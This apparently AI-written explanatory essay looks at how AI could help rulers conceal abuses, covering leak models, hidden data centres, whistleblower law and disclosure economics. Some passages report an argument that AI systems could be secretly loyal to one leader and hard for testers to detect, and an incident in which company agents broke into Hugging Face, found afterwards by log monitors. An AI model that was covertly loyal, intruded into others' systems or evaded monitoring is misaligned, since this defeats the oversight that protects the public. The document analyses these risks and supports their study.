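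Neither case shows a government using AI to forge its own statistics. A government that controls the statistics office may have little use for AI, because it can publish a false total, as several did long before AI existed. AI becomes useful when outsiders can see the detailed records behind the total. In the imagined country, the government closed the public register of contracts, which at least warned the economist that something was wrong. With AI, it could have left the register online and filled it with thousands of invented contracts that matched the official 15%. She would then have had to phone the listed companies and ask whether they had done the work.

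## Does AI make secrets easier to keep?

A government that wanted to fill a public register with thousands of invented contracts used to need many clerks, and any of them could have exposed the fraud. With AI, two or three people could do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about seizing control of a country.

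### Fewer people who could refuse or talk

Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, go on strike or call a journalist. OpenAI's employees used this kind of power to get Sam Altman reinstated in 2023. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove this constraint, because a leader could replace these people with systems that obey only him. They also warn that some AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person, which testers might find very hard to detect.

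The argument depends on AI outperforming the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons, and on governments and armies giving it important work. In April 2025, Forethought described AI this capable as far beyond the systems of the day. It illustrates the danger with imagined scenarios, not real cases.

In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but he openly goes ahead. If AI makes accomplices unnecessary, a leader may not need to hide what he is doing. People would see the change in accurate indicators but could no longer stop it.

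The authors do not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because many people will push for systems that follow the law. An AI workforce that refused illegal orders might even restrain a president better than frightened officials do. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so 1,000 copies may all obey an illegal order or all refuse it, whereas among 1,000 soldiers a few will probably refuse.

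### The arithmetic of a secret

In the simplest model of leaks, N people know a secret and each has a yearly leak rate of p. If they act independently, the expected number of leaks in t years is Npt, and the probability that the secret survives is

exp(−Npt)

Suppose p is 0.001, so each person has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in any year. A secret known to 1,000 people then lasts ten years with probability exp(−10), or about 0.005%. If only 50 people know, the probability is exp(−0.5), or 61%. A leader who used AI to reduce the number of accomplices from 1,000 to 50 would go from almost certain exposure within ten years to a better than even chance of keeping the secret that long.

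The benefit depends heavily on p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from three American scandals to show that a faked moon landing or a similar hoax would have involved too many people to stay secret. For each scandal, Grimes used a generous figure for how many people could have known and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out.

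The scandals were the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, the FBI laboratory's unreliable forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The last two columns below apply the simple formula to his rates.

| Source of the rate | People assumed to know | Yearly leak rate | Ten-year survival with 1,000 people | Ten-year survival with 50 people |
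|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | – | 0.001 | 0.005% | 61% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 0.000245 | 9% | 88% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 0.0000042 | 96% | 99.8% |
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 0.0000041 | 96% | 99.8% |

At the two lowest rates, AI would make little difference, because 1,000 people could probably keep the secret anyway. But those rates are almost certainly too low. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, and he acknowledges that far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 300 did, the rate would be 100 times as high, or about 0.0004.

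Studying only secrets that came out biases the estimate in the other direction. Suppose governments run 100 similar secret programmes and ten become public within six years. The correct leak rate would give each programme a 10% chance of exposure in that time. A researcher who knew only about the ten, and assumed as Grimes did that each had a 50% chance, would get a rate 6.6 times too high. Grimes recognised this problem but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He pointed out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but we know about Watergate, too, because it was exposed.

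People also don't leak independently. A leader can choose loyal staff, and one resignation can encourage others to speak. Suppose a leader has 1,000 staff, with a 50% chance that none of them will ever talk and a 50% chance that each has a leak rate of 0.002. The average rate is still 0.001, but the secret now has about a 50% chance of surviving ten years, not 0.005%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, still assumes independence but states this explicitly.

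The model also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. But the Tuskegee study continued after people raised ethical questions about it in the mid-1960s, until a whistleblower drew wide attention to it in 1972.

Because of these problems, the model can't predict how long a particular secret will last. It does show, however, that the number of people involved matters most when each is fairly likely to talk, independently of the others. If most secrets survive because everyone involved is loyal or afraid, replacing accomplices with AI adds less protection.

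### Can a data centre hide?

A project that needs few people may still need a lot of equipment. The most capable models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which need power, cooling and a building. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its computing equipment can draw about 170 megawatts, and the site cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, a model that infers power from cooling equipment, company disclosures, and information about which chips were available and how efficient they were.

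The type of chip greatly affects estimates of a site's computing capacity. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for the computing capacity of one H100, roughly twice what Nvidia's hardware uses. An analyst who saw only the cooling equipment and assumed Nvidia chips would have estimated the site's capacity at about twice the real figure.

Horinger is a known site, and finding an undeclared one is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well existing methods would find such sites. Satellite images are reliable for sites above about 10 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. At 1 MW the cooling could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. One image classifier detected every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed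 all four of the smaller ones.

A site just small enough to escape could still be important. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 10,000 of them, reaching the 10²⁶ operations at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply would take

10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or a little over nine months. Running a finished model can take far less equipment.

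Sales records provide another way to trace AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. More research could probably identify the owners of all but about a million chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. It adds that satellites can detect the power lines that a large site needs, and that governments could share electricity data more easily than most intelligence.

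All of this assumes the owner has not tried hard to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who did might conceal the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they stress that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment.

Even when a search finds a data centre, satellites probably can't distinguish an AI data centre from any other, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Infrared images can suggest that the data centre is in use, because the chips run constantly and keep the building at a steady temperature, but they can't show what the chips are doing or for whom.

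Watchers have to rely more on people and paperwork to monitor small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's movements could work even if a developer spread its computing over fairly small clusters. This makes the two sides of the argument harder to separate, because AI might replace the insiders who could report a small site.

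### Logs, and machines that can read them

AI systems can leave more evidence than human accomplices do. Two officials can agree on a plan during a walk, but an AI agent works through software that can record its instructions, its outputs and the commands it runs.

In October 2026 OpenAI tested new monitors on the records of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The result is useful evidence that the warning signs were in the logs, but weaker evidence that the monitors would have stopped the breach, because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what had happened. A monitor that raises hundreds of false alarms a day could also pass this test, even if its users learned to ignore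 it.

Finding a problem also requires someone who wants to look for it. According to a letter from 20 members of Congress that Constantin describes, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

Outsiders can sometimes find traces that the company does not control. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Outside investigators also found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. The three writers campaign for whistleblowers and are critics of the company, but Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked.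 Outsiders could detect these agents because they entered other people's computers. A system that only analysed data inside its owner's offices would leave no such traces.

AI could also help watchers who have more records than they can read. Suppose a court gives an investigator 80,000 documents, about as many as the lawyers reviewed in the World Bank case, and 20 of them matter. At five minutes each, reading them all would take her more than three working years. If an AI system finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, she has to read only about 818. She will miss two important documents, and only about one in 45 of those she reads will matter, but she can finish in less than two weeks.

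A government or company under investigation can use the same AI tools as the investigator to find awkward passages before handing over documents, or to search staff messages for a leaker. AI therefore helps the investigator most when she has a right to complete records. If the government chooses what to give her, a faster search won't find what it removed.

### Protection for people who talk

In the leak model, the risk of a leak depends only on the number of people who know the secret (N) multiplied by each person's chance of talking (p). If AI cuts that number from 1,000 to 50, each of the remaining 50 would have to be 20 times as likely to talk for the risk to stay the same. Legal protection could make people more likely to talk, but in late 2026 it was still patchy for AI workers in the United States.

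Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal law covers whistleblowers. The main federal act protects government employees, while private-sector workers depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that employees of publicly traded companies may be protected if they report securities fraud or a breach of securities rules. An engineer who thinks a model would help its owner dominate a country may have no legal breach to report.

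Most state whistleblower laws, though not New York's, protect only people who report lawbreaking. California's SB 53 protects only some AI workers, and only when they report catastrophic risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill sent to a Senate committee in May 2025, would go further. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) worry in *The AI Whistleblower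 Protection Act* that the bill could still leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposals were still pending in August, when Sayidali and colleagues were writing. In late October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, the 20 members of Congress could only ask Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

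Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that some of Google DeepMind's London staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave. Google says it doesn't enforce these clauses against former employees and has changed the terms for new ones. The staff want the clauses removed because a worker deciding whether to speak can't be sure the company will keep its current policy.

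### Which side has evidence?

Evidence including measured sites, traced chips and a tested classifier supports the claim that outsiders can detect large AI projects, but most of it comes from companies that were not trying to hide. The claim that AI will replace accomplices still rests mainly on argument. There is some historical support for its premise that insiders expose secrets, since they exposed all three scandals that Grimes studied. But nobody has shown that a leader has kept a major abuse secret by using AI in place of people.

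The evidence for visibility does not refute the argument about accomplices, because a leader could misuse a data centre that everybody knows about. A better test would be to track how many people an organisation needs to cooperate. If a police intelligence unit went from 400 analysts to 20 while watching a growing number of people, the payroll would show that far fewer people could refuse an order or report an abuse, even if outsiders never learned what the unit's AI systems were doing.

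## What can be inferred from missing or contradictory data?

A published payroll can show how many people a police unit needs. If the government stops publishing it, observers have to decide what to infer from its absence. Economists have argued that withholding information amounts to admitting that it is damaging, but this argument depends on strict conditions. When those conditions fail, governments often have innocent reasons for not publishing.

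### Why silence can amount to a confession

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a man selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. He can say nothing, but he can't lie. If he writes "at least six" on a box, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have written "at least seven". If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

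Economists call this *unravelling*, because silence becomes less attractive step by step. If many sellers stay silent, buyers expect a box to hold 50 apples on average. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling his box. The remaining unlabelled boxes average 25 apples, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label.

Grossman showed that the argument works even with a single seller, which matters here because a government is often the only supplier of its own statistics. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reveals everything.

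An audience can infer bad news from silence only if disclosure is free and verifiable. The audience must also notice the silence, know that the silent party has the information, and be able to punish that party for withholding it. Everyone must also agree on what counts as bad news. These conditions rarely all hold for governments and companies. Voters may not notice that a government has stopped publishing a table, and a company may withhold good results because they would help its competitors.

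Milgrom recognised that his model assumed the buyer could check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops this assumption. If a manager may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, investors can't treat every silence as bad news.

A small illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose the figure is the share of public contracts that a government awards by open competition, and that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A fraction q of governments never collected the figure, and watchers can't tell them from governments that are hiding it. A government that has the figure will publish it only if it is better than what watchers assume about silent governments. This gives a cut-off of

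100√q / (1 + √q)

If q, the chance that a government has no data to report, is 25%, governments with data showing a share below 33% stay silent, and half of all silent governments are hiding something. If q is 1%, the cut-off is 9%, and nine out of ten silent governments are hiding something. Silence is therefore much more suspicious in a country with a well-funded statistics office, where data is less likely to be missing. But even there, a few governments with honest gaps in their records make the worst ones harder to identify.

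### An index made of gaps

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014), in *Measuring Transparency*, used missing data to measure how open governments are. They took 240 economic and social statistics that the World Bank publishes and recorded only whether each country's figure was there, for 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. Their model resembles the ones examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time:

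P(country reports a statistic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ + βT)))

T is the country's transparency, δ is how easy the statistic is to report, and β is how strongly reporting it correlates with reporting the other statistics. If δ is 0 and β is 1, a country with T = 2 reports the statistic 88% of the time, and a country with T = −1 reports it 27% of the time. If β is 0, nothing about the country's transparency can be inferred from a gap in that statistic.

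The World Bank and other international organisations remove figures that fail basic standards, so a government can't get a high score by sending in nonsense. But it gets full credit for a false figure that looks plausible, as inflated growth figures often do.

*Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extended the index to 149 countries and to 2015. Eritrea, one of the world's most repressive states, scores badly, and its score worsens over time. Croatia's score jumps between 1999 and 2000, when its president, Franjo Tuđman, died and his party lost power.

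In earlier research, autocracies with higher transparency scores were more likely to fall to mass protest or become democracies, and had fewer coups. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland explain in *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* that people who might protest need to know what others believe, and published statistics give everyone the same information. A dictator therefore has a reason to withhold ordinary statistics too, so a figure may be missing even if it isn't terrible.

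The updated study repeated 40 of the earlier estimates, and 39 fell within the original margins of error, though many of those margins were wide, which makes the agreement less impressive. The link with transitions to democracy held up well. The link with collapse through revolt or democratisation was statistically significant at the 5% level in only four of nine versions. Most of the results suggesting that transparency helps democracies survive were no longer statistically significant.

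The update also showed that late reporting can easily be mistaken for concealment. The original index recorded a worldwide fall in transparency from 2008 to 2010, during the financial crisis. Most of that fall disappeared after countries sent in late figures and the World Bank filled the gaps. Hollyer and colleagues now leave out the latest five years of data, so the index is of little use for finding out what a government is hiding this year.

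A government may fail to publish data because it is unwilling or because it is unable, and the timing of elections helps to distinguish the two. Bau, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Debt Transparency in Developing Countries*, applied the same method to government debt in 113 countries from 1994 to 2022. Governments reported less about their debt when an election was approaching, except when the election was unexpected or irregular. A shortage of trained staff is unlikely to follow the electoral calendar, so this pattern suggests that some governments chose to withhold the figures.

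### China's youth unemployment rate

On 15 August 2023, China's statistics bureau suspended publication of the urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24. The rate had set records for three months and reached 21.3% in June, Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune. The bureau said its labour statistics needed improvement. *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng, 2023) reports that the bureau's spokesman said the number of students in this age group had risen to over 65 million. The bureau wanted to study whether to count students who look for work before they graduate.

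This was a real question, but the bureau could have kept publishing the old rate while it studied a new one. The timing and the unnecessary gap make it likely that the bureau wanted to avoid political embarrassment.

China's statistics bureau resumed publishing the youth unemployment rate in January 2024, but excluded students. The bureau argued that this would better reflect the situation of young people entering society, and that students should concentrate on their studies, according to Newsday (2024). Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reported the new rate of 14.9% for December 2023. Some economists said the figure was hard to interpret unless the bureau also recalculated earlier months.

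The new definition, which excludes students, could account for the whole fall from 21.3% to 14.9%. Suppose 100 young people were in the labour force in June and about 21 were unemployed. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 were students. If nine of the students had no job, removing all 20 would leave about 12 unemployed among 80, or roughly 15%. If four of the students had no job, the rate would hardly change. The two published rates aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. International standards count students as unemployed if they are looking for work and available to start.

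After the suspension, the government resumed publishing youth unemployment rates under a new definition. The rate was 18% in September 2026, down 0.9 points from August, according to Now Finance's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). August's rate was therefore 18.9%, which Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026) called a record. It is a record only under the new definition, since the old rate had reached 21.3%. TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) gives 17.2% for October. The government has been willing to publish bad figures, but its current series leaves out the 2023 peak.

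Figures can contradict each other without anyone having falsified them. In July 2023 Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, estimated that China's youth unemployment might have been as high as 46.5% that March, when the official rate was about 20%. She counted as unemployed millions of young people who were neither studying nor looking for work, whom official statistics exclude. A contradiction is better evidence of falsification when both sources measure the same thing over the same period and the outside source has proved accurate elsewhere. Online prices met these conditions in Argentina, but night lights meet them less well because their relationship with economic output varies so much.

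### Two American gaps in 2025

The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in a monthly series that goes back to 1948. Nobody interviewed households that month because most of the federal government had shut down after Congress did not agree on its funding. The gap could have looked like a cover-up, since President Trump had fired the head of the labour bureau two months earlier, but the shutdown interrupted both flattering and unflattering statistics.

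In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture cancelled its annual report on how many households struggle to afford food, calling it redundant, costly and politicised. Congress had cut food aid in July, and the report would have been an obvious way to measure the effect. The cancellation is more suspicious than the missing unemployment rate, because the department chose to end this particular report just when its results might have embarrassed the government.

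### How far one gap should move a watcher

Bayes' rule gives the probability of concealment given a gap in the data. Suppose that 5% of governments are seriously concealing a concentration of power, and that data stoppages occur in 60% of those cases and 10% of the others. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real governments.

Among 1,000 governments, 50 are concealing something and 30 of them stop a series. Of the other 950, 95 stop one for reasons such as a budget cut or a new method. A watcher who sees a stoppage should therefore put the probability of concealment at

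30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

This is almost five times the starting figure, but an innocent explanation is still three times as likely as concealment. In countries with weak statistics offices, perhaps 30% of honest governments would stop publishing a series, and the probability of concealment would then be only about 10%.

A second sign of equal strength raises the probability from 24% to 65% if it is independent of the first. The dismissal of an auditor in another ministry might be such a sign. Of the 30 concealing governments, 18 would show both signs, compared with 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones.

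A second missing figure adds little evidence of concealment if it has the same cause as the first. If a government cancels one household survey, its figures for unemployment, poverty and rent may all disappear together, so three missing tables may reflect a single decision. Suppose that after the first figure stops, another stops in 90% of concealing countries and 80% of the others. The second gap then raises the probability of concealment only from 24% to 26%.

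### Iraq before 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments treated the country's evasiveness as strong evidence that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. They had reason to be suspicious, since Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s, and denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. It still could not account for large quantities of material.

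After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a largely American team, searched for the weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. The team found only some munitions from before 1991.

The group's findings help explain why a government without these weapons behaved as if it had them. Iraq had destroyed much of its stock secretly, without inspectors present, so it could not later prove what it had done. Saddam also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to think he might still be dangerous. He hoped to rebuild some of his weapons programmes after sanctions ended, so he had reason to preserve the expertise. According to the report, some of his generals were surprised when he told them shortly before the war that Iraq had no such weapons.

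Unravelling fails in a case like this because the silent party has two audiences. Proof of disarmament would have helped Saddam with the United States but hurt him with Iran.

Iraq's evasive acts also shared causes, so they were not independent evidence. With the illustrative figures above, an analyst who treated five such acts as independent would raise her estimate from 5% to over 99%. If all five came from one policy of bluffing Iran, her estimate should stay close to 24%. The right starting figure for Iraq was much higher than 5%, but counting the same cause repeatedly would still have made her too confident.

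Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no weapons stockpiles. Some officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. But since finding stockpiles would have been evidence that Iraq had them, a serious search that found none was at least weak evidence that it didn't.

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied why analysts failed to recognise that Iraq had disarmed, and thought they should mainly have been less certain. Even better reasoning might not have led them to the right conclusion. The Soviet government was evasive about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk and, unlike Iraq, was hiding a weapons programme.

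### What to do about silence alone

Missing data alone is enough to justify an inquiry but not an accusation. In the illustration, someone who accused every government that stopped publishing a data series would be wrong about three times out of four, while someone who ignored all the stoppages would miss 30 of the 50 governments with something to hide. A gap also doesn't show how bad the missing figure is.

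An analyst should first compare what the government publishes now with what it published in the past. A data series that stops just after a bad reading is more suspicious than one the government never published. The analyst should also check whether less sensitive figures from the same office stopped too, and whether the government has set a date for resuming publication.

She can then make disclosure less risky, for example by offering to let a few trusted outsiders see the records in confidence. An office that never collected the figure could show them its empty files, and a ministry with a real security concern would risk much less than if it published its records. Suppose 70% of concealing governments would refuse this offer, compared with 20% of the others. A refusal would raise the probability of concealment from 24% to just over half. That might be enough for a lender to delay a payment,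 but not nearly enough to justify a war.

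## What makes an indicator hard to manipulate?

A watcher who has to interpret a missing figure is already at a disadvantage, because the government decided what she would see. An indicator's designers can reduce that disadvantage in advance by making the indicator harder to distort. All the usual ways of doing this require watchers to spend more money or accept less accuracy or fairness.

### Evidence that people produce for other reasons

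Some of the best evidence is a by-product of ordinary activity. A factory uses electricity to make things, and a customs office records a foreign country's exports so that it can tax them. Faking such evidence can take nearly as many resources as the activity that normally produces it.

By-products are imperfect indicators because they measure something slightly different from what the watcher wants to know, as night lights do with economic output. They can also lose their value once people know they are being used, since a ministry judged by its electricity bill, for example, can leave the lights on to appear more active.

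It also helps to use sources under separate control. Venezuela's opposition could expose the official result as false because its witnesses had their own copies of the tally sheets. The protection depends on how many independent people a government would have to win over, and there may be far fewer of them than there are sources.

In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe how the World Bank combines 35 sources, including household and business surveys and expert assessments, to rate over 200 economies on six aspects of governance. They argue that a government can't easily improve such ratings by changing only the policies that an index tracks, though they accept that ideology and recent events can influence people's answers. The Bank doesn't merge the six ratings into one score, partly because many sources feed into more than one rating. Two ratings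 can therefore move together just because they share a source.

Adding more measures doesn't necessarily prevent manipulation. Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop those who cheat on tests. Somebody also has to work out how people could game each new measure.

### How to divide the weight

Suppose an index is a weighted average of two indicators, and the weights add up to 1. As in the earlier model, the distortion is the benefit divided by the cost, so the watched actor lowers an indicator with weight w and cost parameter c by

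m = w/c

Only a share w of this distortion reaches the index, so the indicator contributes w²/c to the total distortion. If one indicator is easy to distort (c = 1) and the other is hard to distort (c = 4), the total depends on the weights as follows.

| Weight on the cheap indicator | Weight on the costly indicator | Distortion of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.31 |
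| 0% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.20 |

Relying entirely on the indicator that is harder to fake gives the actor the strongest reason to fake it. Moving a fifth of the weight to the easier indicator reduces the harder one's contribution to the distortion from 0.25 to 0.16. The easier indicator adds only 0.04, because its low weight gives the actor little reason to fake it. In this model, the best weights are proportional to how hard each indicator is to fake, so the harder one gets four times the weight of the easier one.

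Random error is a reason to spread the weight more evenly. If each indicator also has an independent error with a variance of 1, the error in the index has a variance of 0.68 with the 20/80 split and 0.50 with equal weights. The average squared error, counting both distortion and noise, is smallest when the indicator that is easier to manipulate gets a little over 40% of the weight. If that indicator were also the noisier one, it should get less.

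A shared source can eliminate the benefit of spreading an index's weight across figures. Suppose both figures come from the same office, and the actor can get one clerk to lower them together, with a cost parameter of 1. He then gains from the full weight of the index, so he lowers both figures by one point. This makes the index one point too low, however the designer divided the weights.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

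A designer who chooses weights this way needs to know how hard each indicator is to distort. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this for 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones, and some applicants change their habits to get bigger loans. The researchers built an app that collected similar data, and they paid people according to what it recorded.

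The researchers first offered people randomly chosen rewards for single actions, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received in a week. This showed how easily people could change each habit. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

The researchers then built two kinds of rules for guessing a person's income and other traits. The standard rules weighted whatever had best predicted the trait when nobody had a reason to pretend. The *robust* rules also accounted for how people would change their behavior in response to the rule. For example, high earners tended to send fewer texts, so the standard income rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.1 cents because people can easily stop texting for a week.

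Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings by using their phones the way a high earner would, for example. The researchers randomly chose which rule they used to judge each person and whether that person saw the formula. The error below is the typical gap between what a person was paid and what the researchers would have paid if they had judged the trait correctly.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
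|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules made them 23% less accurate. The robust rules, which anticipate manipulation, were only 9.3% less accurate when disclosed than the standard rules were when hidden, so they avoided more than half of the loss in accuracy. These figures combine all the traits. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant, and phone habits explained only about 3% of the differences in income to begin with.

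Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found the rules about twice as easy to game as someone at the 10th. Much of the robust rules' advantage came from allowing for these differences, which fits Frankel and Kartik's theory that data become less informative because people differ in their ability to game them.

Intuition was a poor substitute for measuring the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond, and the costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs.

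The experiment's results are encouraging for openness, but its participants could only change how they used their phones. They could not rewrite the app's records or have the researchers dismissed. The same experiment can't be run on governments, because it would require paying randomly chosen ones to hide abuses such as political imprisonment. Designers of power indicators therefore have to use past behaviour to estimate how hard each indicator is to manipulate. Martinez's finding that autocracies inflate public investment but not trade is one example of such evidence.

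### Audits by lottery

Checking everything is usually too expensive, and officials can prepare for an inspection if they know the date. With random audits, inspectors make only a few checks, but every official risks being checked without warning.

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery spent federal money. J-PAL, a research network that studies policies against poverty, lists the main forms of corruption as procurement fraud, diversion of funds and inflated invoices. According to Varella (2020), *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the main study covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 of the audits were repeat visits. Because the lottery decided who was audited earlier, researchers could compare municipalities that had already been audited with those facing their first audit.

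Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. In the model they fitted to the data, most of the reduction came from officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

An 8% reduction is modest, but it probably understates the lottery's effect. Officials in municipalities that had never been audited also knew that theirs might be drawn. If this made them more honest, the comparison leaves that benefit out.

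An audit lottery deters theft only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose a mayor can steal 100,000 reais and auditors would certainly find the theft if they came. With a 10% chance of an audit, a penalty worth more than 1 million reais should deter him. With a 2% chance, the penalty has to exceed 5 million. A president whose friends run the courts faces almost no penalty, so a random audit of his office may produce an accurate report but have no effect.

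Random audits also use up time on honest places, and people can move their misconduct to something the auditors don't examine. A mayor who expects checks on federal money might steal local money instead, much as Ghana's parties took voters to registration centres without observers. And if the president's office runs the audit lottery in private, it can spare his allies.

### Secrets, rotation and late choices

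People can't easily game a measure they don't know about. Manheim compares secret measures to exam questions, which work best when examiners replace them after one use. People gradually work out what is being measured by seeing who gets rewarded. The officials who keep the secret may also leak it, especially if good results reflect well on them too.

Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a lender that kept its rule for approving loans secret. A fraudster tested the rule with 30 SIM cards for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The lender had no warning because the rule had seemed to work until then.

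Another option is to choose part of the measure after the period it covers has ended. Manheim recommends limiting this to details, such as the weights or which measures to discard, because someone who can choose everything afterwards can justify any verdict. A late choice also delays feedback and can look like favouritism. He suggests letting someone with no stake in the result choose, or announcing in advance that a lottery will decide.

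In the weighting model, such a lottery can reduce the index's error without requiring watchers to collect more measures. Suppose there are ten possible measures, each with a cost parameter of 1. If watchers always use the same three with equal weights, the actor lowers each by a third of a point, and the index is wrong by 0.33. If they use all ten with equal weights, it is wrong by 0.10. If they instead announce all ten but draw three at the end of the year, each measure has a 30% chance of carrying a third of the weight. Its expected weight is therefore 0.1, so the actor lowers each of the ten by 0.1. The index is again wrong by 0.10, but the watchers collect just three measures.

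Choosing an index's measures by random draw assumes that the evidence still exists at the time of the draw and that nobody can alter it afterwards. An index based on three measures will also be noisier than one based on ten, and a government with a poor score may reasonably complain that it was unlucky in the draw.

### Protecting the people who publish

None of this helps if a president can dismiss the statistician who announces the result. Simple protections include a fixed term for the head of the agency, release dates announced months ahead, and written rules on who may change the data and when. The staff of *Doing Business* had almost no written rules to cite when their managers asked for a better score for China. A publisher should also not sell advice to the governments it rates. The World Bank sold advice to Saudi Arabia while rating it.

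Strong protection against dismissal also shields publishers who are careless or biased. One remedy is to let outsiders check their work while keeping the protection in place.

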